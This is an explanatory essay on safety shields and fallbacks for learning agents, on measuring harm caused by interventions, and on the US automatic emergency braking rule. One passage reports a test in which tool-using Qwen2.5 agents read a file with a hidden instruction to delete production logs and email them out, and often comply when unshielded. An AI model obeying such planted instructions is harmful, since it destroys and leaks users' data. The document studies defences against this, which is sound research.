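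A wrapped agent can also reach the goal but do worse than the fallback in other respects. In another task, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. The fallback alone scored −660 on average. With the weakest agent and the most cautious setting, the wrapped vehicle reached the opening every time but scored −1,148. It may have spent longer in the contaminated zone, taken a longer route or both.

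Across all four tasks, wrapping the weakest agents gave significantly lower scores than the fallback alone in 15 of 24 comparisons and higher scores in one. With the best-trained agents, the wrapped system beat the fallback in 23 of 24. A good agent can therefore make the wrapper well worth using, but this is an experimental result and not part of the guarantee.

### A fallback that never fails

Other proofs do concern safety, and their results are stated as certain. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) add a safety shield to an agent trained with Dyna-Q, which learns from both real experience and a model of the environment. They prove that the shielded agent never violates the safety constraints if it starts in a state the fallback can handle.

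The assumption about the fallback is almost as strong as the conclusion. From every state the fallback covers, each action it allows must lead only to safe states that it also covers. Jin and colleagues assume they are given such a controller and cite other work on how to build one. The proof then takes one sentence, because the shield executes only actions that satisfy this condition.

When the agent's plan looks unsafe, the predictive shield proposed by Jin and colleagues simulates a few steps ahead, including its own future interventions, and picks the safe action that makes the most progress. They tested it in a small grid world, training the agent on one map and then putting new obstacles across its usual path. The unshielded agent hit an obstacle. A shield that could only stop the agent kept it safe but left it stuck indefinitely. With one step of lookahead, the predictive shield got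 the agent past the obstacles, but with none the agent went in a loop.

On a second map, a gate on the agent's path stayed closed until the third time step. The stop-only shield did best because waiting at the gate happened to be the quickest option, but it would have left the agent stuck there if the gate had stayed shut. The predictive shield's routes were about 6% longer than the optimum on average.

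The theorem doesn't distinguish between these shields, because a robot that stands still forever violates no constraint. A designer who wants to prevent blocked doorways could add a constraint, since the set of safe states in the theorem can change over time. The set could exclude the doorway from step 20 onwards. Stopping there would then no longer qualify as a fallback, and somebody would have to build one that gets the robot out in time.

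### When the fallback can fail by chance

Suppose a warehouse robot's brakes fail once in 100,000 uses. To guarantee with certainty that the robot is safe, its designer has to account for every possible transition, however unlikely, and so must treat any state in which failed brakes could lead to a collision as unsafe. In a busy warehouse, that may be every state in which the robot moves. The designer can either forbid the robot to move, which makes the guarantee useless, or leave brake failure out of the model, in which case the guarantee holds only if the brakes work.

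The omitted risk also grows with use. If 1,000 such robots each brake 50 times a day, the chance that at least one set of brakes fails is about 39% in a day and 97% in a week. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) note more generally in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that over unlimited time, the probability of violating a safety constraint is often one.

Defenders of absolute guarantees can reasonably answer that designers should plan for everything that could happen within stated limits. Jin and colleagues suggest that if a moving obstacle can travel at most one cell per step, the shield should treat every cell it could reach as occupied. For brakes, the designer could assume the weakest braking that the manufacturer's tests allow. The proof then holds for any agent and doesn't require estimating how often anything happens.

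Such a proof can also be part of a probabilistic argument. If harm is impossible while the brakes perform as specified, then the probability of harm is at most the probability that they fail to. With ten interventions per run and one brake failure per 100,000 interventions, that is at most 0.01% per run. Because the proof rules out every other cause of harm in the model, engineers can concentrate on testing the brakes. This seems to me the best argument for absolute guarantees, although it limits the probability of harm rather than guaranteeing that none occurs.

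Planning for every possible obstacle move also makes the shield intervene more often. By the third step, an obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells, more than half the cells in the grids that Jin and colleagues used. The shield overrides an agent heading for any of the 25, but the obstacle will be in only one, so most of these overrides are false triggers. A stricter guarantee against collisions can therefore increase any harm that the constraints don't cover.

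### Choosing the least risky action

The alternative is to accept that every action carries some risk and calculate it. Jansen and colleagues propose a shield that calculates, for each available action, the lowest probability of harm that any later behaviour could achieve. It then blocks any action whose risk is more than 1/δ times that of the safest action. At δ = 0.8, the shield allows actions with up to 1.25 times the lowest risk, and at δ = 1 it allows only the least risky actions.

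This shield assumes little about its fallback, which is the least risky action in the model. Such an action always exists, even when every option is dangerous, and the calculation includes its risk. The theorem guarantees only that the shield never removes the safest course of action, not that the agent will take it.

The calculation assumes ideal behaviour after the current action, but the agent actually resumes control. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices could still lead to harm with high probability. Suppose a robot at a junction proposes to go round a loading bay, with a 2% risk of a collision. The alternative is a narrow passage, where the risk is 1% if the robot drives carefully, but this robot speeds in narrow passages, which raises the risk to 10%. At δ = 0.8, a shield that covers only the junction blocks the route round the bay and sends the robot into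 the passage. A shield based on the identity would use the 10% figure and would not intervene.

A shield that also covered the passage could stop the speeding. But covering every state takes a lot of computation, and Jansen and colleagues shielded only the two to eight crossings nearest the exit in their warehouse test. Even full coverage doesn't cap the total risk, because the tolerance applies separately at every step. Ten choices in a row, each with 1.25 times the lowest risk, can multiply the risk by about nine.

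The shields still helped in most of the experiments. In the arcade game Pac-Man, a shield raised a learning agent's win rate during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts in a large maze, the agent never won either way. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to avoid being surrounded. In the warehouse, shielding eight crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These results support the claim that the shielded agent does better than the agent alone, although the shielded agent also learned from different experience.

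### Keeping the total below a limit

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to get a fixed bound on risk from this kind of shield. In one example, the agent makes two choices, each of which lets it take or avoid a 10% risk, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the last step. The total risk is 10% if the agent avoids both optional risks, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. Under a limit of 20%, the agent may therefore take either optional risk but not both. A shield with δ = 0.5 is based only on the current state and allows each of them, so the agent can take both and exceed the limit.

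Heck and colleagues remedy this by keeping a running total of how much riskier each choice was than the safest one, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. This is the same kind of sum as in the identity, with the safest possible behaviour as the comparator. In the example, the limit is 10 percentage points above the unavoidable risk. The first avoidable risk uses 9 of those points, and the second would use another 8.1, so the shield blocks the second.

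A shield observes only the current run, but a limit on the probability of disaster applies across all possible runs. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit is 50%. An agent that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, while an agent that chooses it in both always causes a disaster. A shield that allows the disastrous action in both rooms lets the second agent exceed the limit, but one that blocks it in either room interferes with an agent that would have met the limit. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it.

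A designer who wants the guarantee must therefore accept some unnecessary interventions. The cautious shield assumes the worst about the runs it can't see. It guarantees that risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions. Heck and colleagues get better results by building a list of allowed choices and checking the total risk each time they add one. In the example, such a shield might allow the disastrous action in one room and block it in the other.

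These bounds cover the fallback's harm, provided the model includes it. The fallback is again the safest available action, and its remaining risk counts towards the limit. No shield can guarantee a lower risk than that, so if the safest possible behaviour leads to harm in 2% of runs, a 1% limit can't be met.

### A halt that counts as harmless

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies a fixed bound to software agents. It reduces everything the agent has done to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. The shield lists the tool calls allowed for each combination of facts. The method uses logs to estimate where each call could lead, and widens the estimates to allow for limited data. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest probability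 of harm for any agent that uses only allowed calls.

The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that no agent behind the shield exceeds this probability within the task's time limit. A company can therefore replace its language model without repeating the analysis, as long as the tools and the rest of the environment stay the same.

Baheri and Wei's shield always allows HALT, an action that hands control to a human and ends the task. They assume that HALT leads to a safe state with probability one from any state where harm has not yet happened, so halting adds nothing to the certified risk. They prove that a shield allowing only HALT has a certified risk of zero, though they also call such a shield useless.

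The assumption that halting is harmless also implies that halting the agent never makes the risk higher than it would be without the safety layer. But if halting causes harm 1% of the time and the blocked call would have caused harm 0.5% of the time, each such intervention raises the risk by half a percentage point, and the certificate stays the same.

The method performed well when its assumptions held. On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, one shield had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. The true risk stayed below the certified risk for all 100 sets of logs at each of two sample sizes. Baheri and Wei then tested a simulated file system with a scripted agent and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives the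 results for 150 runs per agent, with the language models on their least random setting.

| Agent | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success with shield | Neither, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 44.7% |

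The shield prevented every harmful outcome the experiment counted. It even helped the 3-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in only 3.3% of runs without it. When the shield blocked a call, it let the model try again, and it halted the run only after four blocked calls in a row. The model often used the extra attempts to get the confirmation it had skipped.

The last column covers runs that the certificate leaves out, in which the agent neither finished the task nor caused any harm that the experiment counted. In these runs, the smallest model always ended in a halt. Some of them may have left files or permissions in a bad state. The experiment recorded the agent's location, its write permission, its confirmation and whether it had made a destructive call. It didn't record whether a task was half-finished, so the certificate couldn't assign different risks to halting midway and halting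 at the start.

A designer could add such a fact and give HALT a probability of harm in each state. The calculation would work the same way, but the certified risk would be higher. In the database move, halting after the first step locks customers out. If that led to serious harm 2% of the time, no shield that let the move begin could have a certified risk below 2%, because the worst allowed agent would close access and halt. The designer could lower the figure by removing HALT at that point and making the agent continue to a safe stopping point, but the method requires HALT to be available in every state, so that rule would also have to change.

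## How can the harm caused by interventions be measured?

Researchers can simulate what would have happened without an intervention, review interventions one at a time, or compare groups of machines with and without the safety layer. They always have to infer the harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a car brakes for a child at the kerb, the child stays there, and the driver behind hits the car. The crash is induced harm if the child would have stayed there anyway, but unresolved harm if she would have stepped out and been hit had the car not braked. The damage to the cars is the same in both cases, so researchers can't use it to tell them apart.

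The main methods get round this in different ways.

| Method | What stands in for the unseen outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged triggers | A simulation without the override | Depends on how the simulated people behave |
| Review of every hard intervention | A reviewer's judgement | Leaves out dangers the layer missed |
| Comparison of fleets | Similar machines without the layer | The machines and their users differ in other ways |
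| Randomised trial | Machines assigned by chance to another setting | Needs huge numbers when harm is rare |

### Replaying logged triggers

An analyst replays a trigger by taking the recording up to the moment of the override, removing the override and simulating the next few seconds. The aviation studies in an earlier section did much the same with artificial encounters. Waymo's 2020 crash data included simulated collisions because the company wanted to know what its cars would have done if their human test drivers had not taken over.

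Replay works well when the road was empty, since a car that had not braked would have driven on. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on what people would have done. Suppose a fleet's cars brake 100 times for pedestrians standing at the kerb, causing four injuries among following drivers. If the simulated pedestrians step out and get hit in 10% of the replays, the layer prevented ten injuries and did more good than harm. At 2%, it prevented only two and did more harm than good. The recordings can't show which figure is right, because the cars braked every time.

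A developer can avoid this problem by running the layer in shadow mode, in which it records when it would have braked but can't apply the brakes. The analyst then sees what happens without the override, including whatever the driver does to avoid a crash. That gives a direct count of false triggers. However, the analyst has to simulate how the driver behind would have reacted to a sudden stop. Shadow mode is also hard to justify for a driverless car that relies on the layer, because nobody else is there to brake.

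### Reviewing every hard intervention

The Zoox investigation reviewed individual hard-braking events case by case. This method is good at finding causes, such as software that brakes for motorcyclists approaching from behind. It can also pick up near misses, such as when rear camera footage shows that a following driver had to brake at the limit of the tyres to avoid a crash.

A review is less reliable for counting benefits. In the fleet example from an earlier section, the layer brakes for eight real threats and 50 false ones per million kilometres. If reviewers misjudge 10% of each kind, they correctly label 7.2 of the real threats but also count five false ones as real. The total of 12.2 overstates the number of useful interventions by about half. When false triggers outnumber correct ones, even a careful reviewer will tend to overcount the useful interventions.

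The reviewers may also be the company's own staff, and a company can defend almost any braking by pointing to something that might have moved into the road. It helps if the reviewers estimate the danger using only the recording up to the trigger, before they learn what happened next. But even careful review will miss the threats for which the layer failed to brake, because in those cases there is no intervention to review.

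### Comparing fleets

Fleet studies compare the crash rates of cars with and without automatic braking, so they don't need to determine what would have happened in any particular event. They count crashes in which the car is hit from behind, whether or not anyone can explain them. A fair comparison is difficult because people who buy a car with automatic braking may drive further than others, or on different roads.

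Some researchers correct for this by using a control group of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. They reason that a car's own braking system shouldn't affect how often other vehicles run into it, so these crashes indicate how much the car was exposed to traffic. If equipped cars drive 20% more, other vehicles should hit them from behind about 20% more often, and dividing by the number of these crashes removes the effect of the extra driving.

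The correction goes wrong if automatic braking itself causes crashes from behind. Suppose that braking halves the number of crashes in which a car strikes the vehicle ahead but raises the number in which it is struck by 20%, as in Cicchino's 2017 results. For two groups of cars that drive the same distance, the study would see this:

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Striking the vehicle ahead | 1,000 | 500 |
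| Struck from behind | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Striking crashes per struck crash | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The study would report a 58% reduction in striking crashes, because 0.50/1.20 = 0.42, when the true reduction is 50%. It would not count the 200 additional crashes from behind as a harm, and each one would make the reported reduction larger.

A larger sample would make the 58% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. The bias can also understate a reduction. In Cicchino's data, cars with a warning alone had 27% fewer striking crashes and 13% fewer struck crashes. A study that used struck crashes as its control would calculate 0.73/0.87 = 0.84 and report a 16% reduction.

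But the correction is right if the extra struck crashes come from extra driving. If equipped cars drove 20% further and braking halved their striking crashes per mile, they would have 600 striking crashes and 1,200 struck ones. The ratio would correctly be 0.50, while striking crashes per vehicle would fall by only 40%. Counts of these two crash types alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

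The study of pickup trucks mentioned earlier, *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, used struck crashes as its control but also reported a rate per registered vehicle. Dividing the per-vehicle ratio for striking crashes by the ratio from the control method gives the change in struck crashes per vehicle. In the table above, 0.50/0.42 recovers the 20% increase. If the two methods agree, the number of struck crashes per vehicle barely changed, and any bias in the control method is probably small. A larger bias could still be hidden if the equipped trucks were struck more often because of their braking but also drove less, which would offset the increase.

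To tell these apart, researchers need an independent measure of exposure, such as odometer readings. They could also use a crash type that automatic braking is unlikely to influence, such as being hit after standing at a red light for ten seconds. Any study that uses struck crashes as a control should at least publish the struck rate, so readers can see whether it changed.

### A randomised trial of less eager triggers

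Randomisation removes the bias that arises when people who buy a system differ from those who don't. Good randomised trials of safety layers are rare, but cardiologists ran one on the implanted defibrillator. This device monitors the heart and intervenes when it beats dangerously fast, with either a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. Sometimes it intervenes for a harmless fast rhythm. The treatment can be painful, and it may provoke the kind of rhythm it is meant to stop.

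The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings. All were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. With the conventional setting, the device treated heart rates from 170 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds and rates from 200 after one second. With the high-rate setting, it treated only rates from 200, after 2.5 seconds. With the delayed setting, it treated rates from 170 after 60 seconds, rates from 200 after 12 seconds and rates from 250 after 2.5 seconds.

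| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Treated for a harmless rhythm | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Treated for a dangerous type of rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the high-rate and delayed settings, which triggered treatment less readily, each cut wrong treatments by more than three quarters. Most of the wrong treatments prevented were bursts of pacing rather than shocks. Deaths roughly halved with the high-rate setting, a statistically significant difference. They also fell with the delayed setting, but that difference narrowly missed significance.

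The second row of results is the most useful for measuring harm. Doctors classed those treatments as appropriate, and a case-by-case review would have counted them as successes. Yet patients whose devices gave far fewer of them did not die more often. Many of the rhythms would evidently have stopped without treatment, so treating them was a false trigger under the definitions used here. The trial could show this because it included patients whose devices delayed treatment.

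It is less clear why fewer patients died. One possible reason is that unnecessary treatment damages the heart or disturbs its rhythm. In a later analysis of the same patients, Anne-Christine Ruwald and colleagues found that people who had received inappropriate treatment were about 2.6 times as likely to die, and those who had received an appropriate shock about six times as likely. But a failing heart can cause both the treatment and the death, and nobody randomised patients to receive a shock. The conventional setting was still associated with about twice the risk of death after the analysis accounted for the treatments, so the treatments may not explain the whole difference, or chance may have contributed to it.

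There is a serious possibility that the difference in deaths was due to chance, because only 71 patients died in the entire trial. Another large trial, ADVANCE III, also made defibrillators wait longer and reduced the number of treatments, but it found no significant difference in deaths. The evidence that waiting longer reduces unnecessary treatment is therefore very strong, while the evidence that it saves lives is good but weaker, and how it would do so remains uncertain.

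Carmakers could copy the design without switching off automatic braking in anyone's car. They could use a software update to randomly assign cars a more sensitive or less sensitive trigger, then compare all crashes in the two groups. If one car in 100 is struck from behind each year, detecting a 20% increase would take about 43,000 cars in each group for a year (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect). That is a small number for a large manufacturer. But if one car in 100,000 were involved in a fatal rear-end crash each year, detecting a 20% increase in those crashes would take about 43 million cars in each group.

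Consent is harder to obtain for a trial of braking software than for a medical trial. A defibrillator patient can agree to take part and bears nearly all the risk, but a braking trial also puts the driver behind the test car at risk without that driver's agreement. Still, manufacturers already change braking software without asking other drivers, and they learn much less from those changes without a control group.

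### The dispute over the US braking standard

The lack of such evidence became a practical problem when the United States decided to make automatic braking compulsory. Congress ordered a standard in 2021, and the regulator, NHTSA, issued it in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard, known as FMVSS 127, requires systems to work at speeds up to about 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must avoid any contact with the target, at speeds up to 62 mph.

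Carmakers objected that the regulator had not quantified false triggers or the rear-end crashes they cause. The regulator replied that no data existed to do this, and assumed that the rate of false triggers would stay the same. It added two tests for false triggers. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. For anything those tests missed, it relied on its power to order recalls of defective vehicles.

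The two tests show whether a car brakes falsely in two situations that have fooled such systems before, but they can't establish how often it brakes falsely on the road. A car that brakes falsely 50 times per million kilometres does so once every 20,000 kilometres on average, and a track test covers a few hundred metres. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 50 per million kilometres, a tester would have to drive about 60,000 kilometres on ordinary roads without the car braking falsely.

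The regulator's stronger argument was the size of the benefits. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, cites the regulator's estimates that the rule would cost $354 million a year and have net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Adding the cost back gives total benefits of 17 to 21 times the cost. Induced harm would have to cancel about 94% of these benefits before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

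Cicchino's figures suggest it would cancel much less. If the two kinds of crash are equally common and equally severe, a 20% increase in one cancels 40% of the gain from halving the other. Reducing the regulator's benefits by 40% would still leave them at 10 to 13 times the cost.

That calculation may make the rule look better than it is, because it uses the average effect of having automatic braking at all, and most new cars already had it before the rule. The rule's effect is the difference between the systems carmakers would have sold anyway and systems that pass its tests, which require braking at higher speeds and detecting pedestrians in the dark. Those extra interventions could involve more false triggers for each crash they prevent.

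A few false triggers per vehicle could cause as many injuries as automatic emergency braking prevents. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the regulator expected the braking rule to prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks annually, so if the estimate covers the lifetimes of one year's vehicles, the rule prevents about one injury for every 670 of them. If one false trigger in 1,000 injures somebody, an average of 1.5 additional false triggers per vehicle, or about one every ten years, would cancel out all the prevented injuries.

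The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the result shows why recalls are a poor safeguard here. Hardly any owner would complain about one odd braking event in a decade. Recalls work better when a fault recurs in one model, but even then they can be slow, as the unfinished Freightliner investigation shows.

### Does the risk fall as following cars get automatic braking?

The regulator also argued that crashes from behind would become less common as the cars behind gained automatic braking too. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US, including heavy pickups and vans.

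However, it only reduces the problem. If every following vehicle had the system and it prevented 36% of these crashes (the figure for junctions with traffic lights), 20 additional crashes from behind would fall to about 13. Many older cars will lack the system for years, and the rule does not cover motorcycles or heavy lorries. Land Line reports that a separate US proposal on automatic braking for heavy trucks was still on the regulatory agenda for 2026.

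In its November 2026 press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reports that preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles found problems with consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Automatic braking in following cars may therefore help least at high speed, when a sudden stop ahead is most dangerous.

### The fight over zero contact

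In June 2024 several carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to change the rule. They asked it to tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h, to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, and to let them fit a switch that turns the system off. NHTSA (2024) refused all three requests that November but made some smaller corrections.

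The zero-contact requirement affects false triggers because it affects when a car brakes. The Alliance pointed to tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds relative to the predicted collision. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in that time. If it starts braking 0.15 seconds after the last safe moment and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the target at about 19 km/h. A manufacturer whose car must pass every run therefore has to set the trigger earlier to allow for this variation, when the prediction of a collision is less certain.

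Yet the change the carmakers asked for would hardly have helped. Permitting contact at 10 km/h shortens the braking distance by only about half a metre, which lets a car start braking 0.04 seconds later at 40 km/h and less than 0.02 seconds later at 100 km/h. Letting cars fail an occasional test run would have reduced the pressure to brake early more, but it would also have let manufacturers sell cars that sometimes hit the target.

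NHTSA answered that the rule does not dictate when or how hard a car brakes, and that manufacturers control the variation between their own vehicles. This is formally correct, but for a given strength of braking, a test that allows no contact does set the latest moment at which the car can start to brake. The agency's argument that the technology was improving fast was stronger. It cited IIHS results in which the share of vehicles avoiding a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. One vehicle in the agency's own tests had met the requirements and cost less than the average new car.

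None of those results measures false triggers, though. A manufacturer can improve its score with better sensors, or simply by making the car brake more readily. Only the steel plate and parked-car tests penalise braking too readily.

The rule does not allow an off switch, which is also a choice about induced harm. Drivers who experience false braking could use a switch to protect themselves and the people behind them, but they would then lose the system's protection against real dangers, as the F-16 developers feared their pilots would. The rule does permit the system to deactivate itself in certain situations.

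### The proposal of November 2026

The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the amendments it had made in response to the petitions. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, according to National Law Review, but the September 2029 deadline stayed in place.

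On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the 2029 deadline to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and to 2032 for small ones. The 2029 deadline remains the law until the regulator issues a final rule. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* correctly describes the document as a notice of proposed rulemaking, but several other reports treated the change as final. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* states that the regulator "has extended" the deadline, and the regulator's own headline suggests the same.

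The notice attributes the delay to doubts about compliance. In a passage that Land Line quotes, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles, and so unable to sell them. In 2024, by contrast, the agency insisted that carmakers could comply by 2029.

The notice also reopens the question of induced harm, on which NHTSA previously said no evidence existed. According to the agency, the notice requests comments and performance data on whether the rule is practicable, on false-positive braking and on the safety risks of unexpected braking. Anyone may reply within 60 days of the notice's publication in the Federal Register.

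The industry welcomed the proposal. John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, predicted that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers, Boursorama reports. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The group also opposes any weakening of the requirements.

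SlashGear suggests that the agency might reconsider the mandate if commenters show that unexpected braking is a significant danger. The agency could change the tests, but it could not drop the standard without Congress, because the 2021 law requires one.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

A government that compels millions of people to buy a safety device should know whether the device hurts anyone, and the carmakers' position rests on that principle. The regulator had no data showing that the rate of false triggers would stay the same, so it assumed that it would, and this assumption happened to favour the rule.

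But if missing data were enough to block a rule, the companies best placed to collect the data would have a reason not to. Manufacturers design the triggers, and many of them can retrieve recordings from cars on the road. A large carmaker could also use a software update to run a randomised trial of trigger settings, which the regulator can't do. Those who hold the evidence should therefore have to produce it, particularly when they claim that the harm is large.

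Carmakers have a reason to withhold evidence of frequent false braking. Submitting it would strengthen the industry's case against the rule, but it would also invite a recall and lawsuits over their existing cars. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting companies pool their records through an independent body that publishes only combined results. MITRE's study of 98 million vehicles shows that carmakers are willing to share crash data on such terms.

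The regulator should still have to replace the assumption of no change with a range. It could have calculated the benefits assuming no increase in cars being hit from behind, Cicchino's 20% increase, and the increase that would cancel those benefits. On the figures above, the rule would probably have passed, and the carmakers would have had a specific number to dispute.

Waiting for better evidence could also do harm. The regulator estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths, minus any that manufacturers prevent voluntarily in the meantime. A delay is easier to justify if somebody uses it to measure false triggers. In the proposal, the regulator asks for that data but, going by its announcement, does not require any company to supply it.
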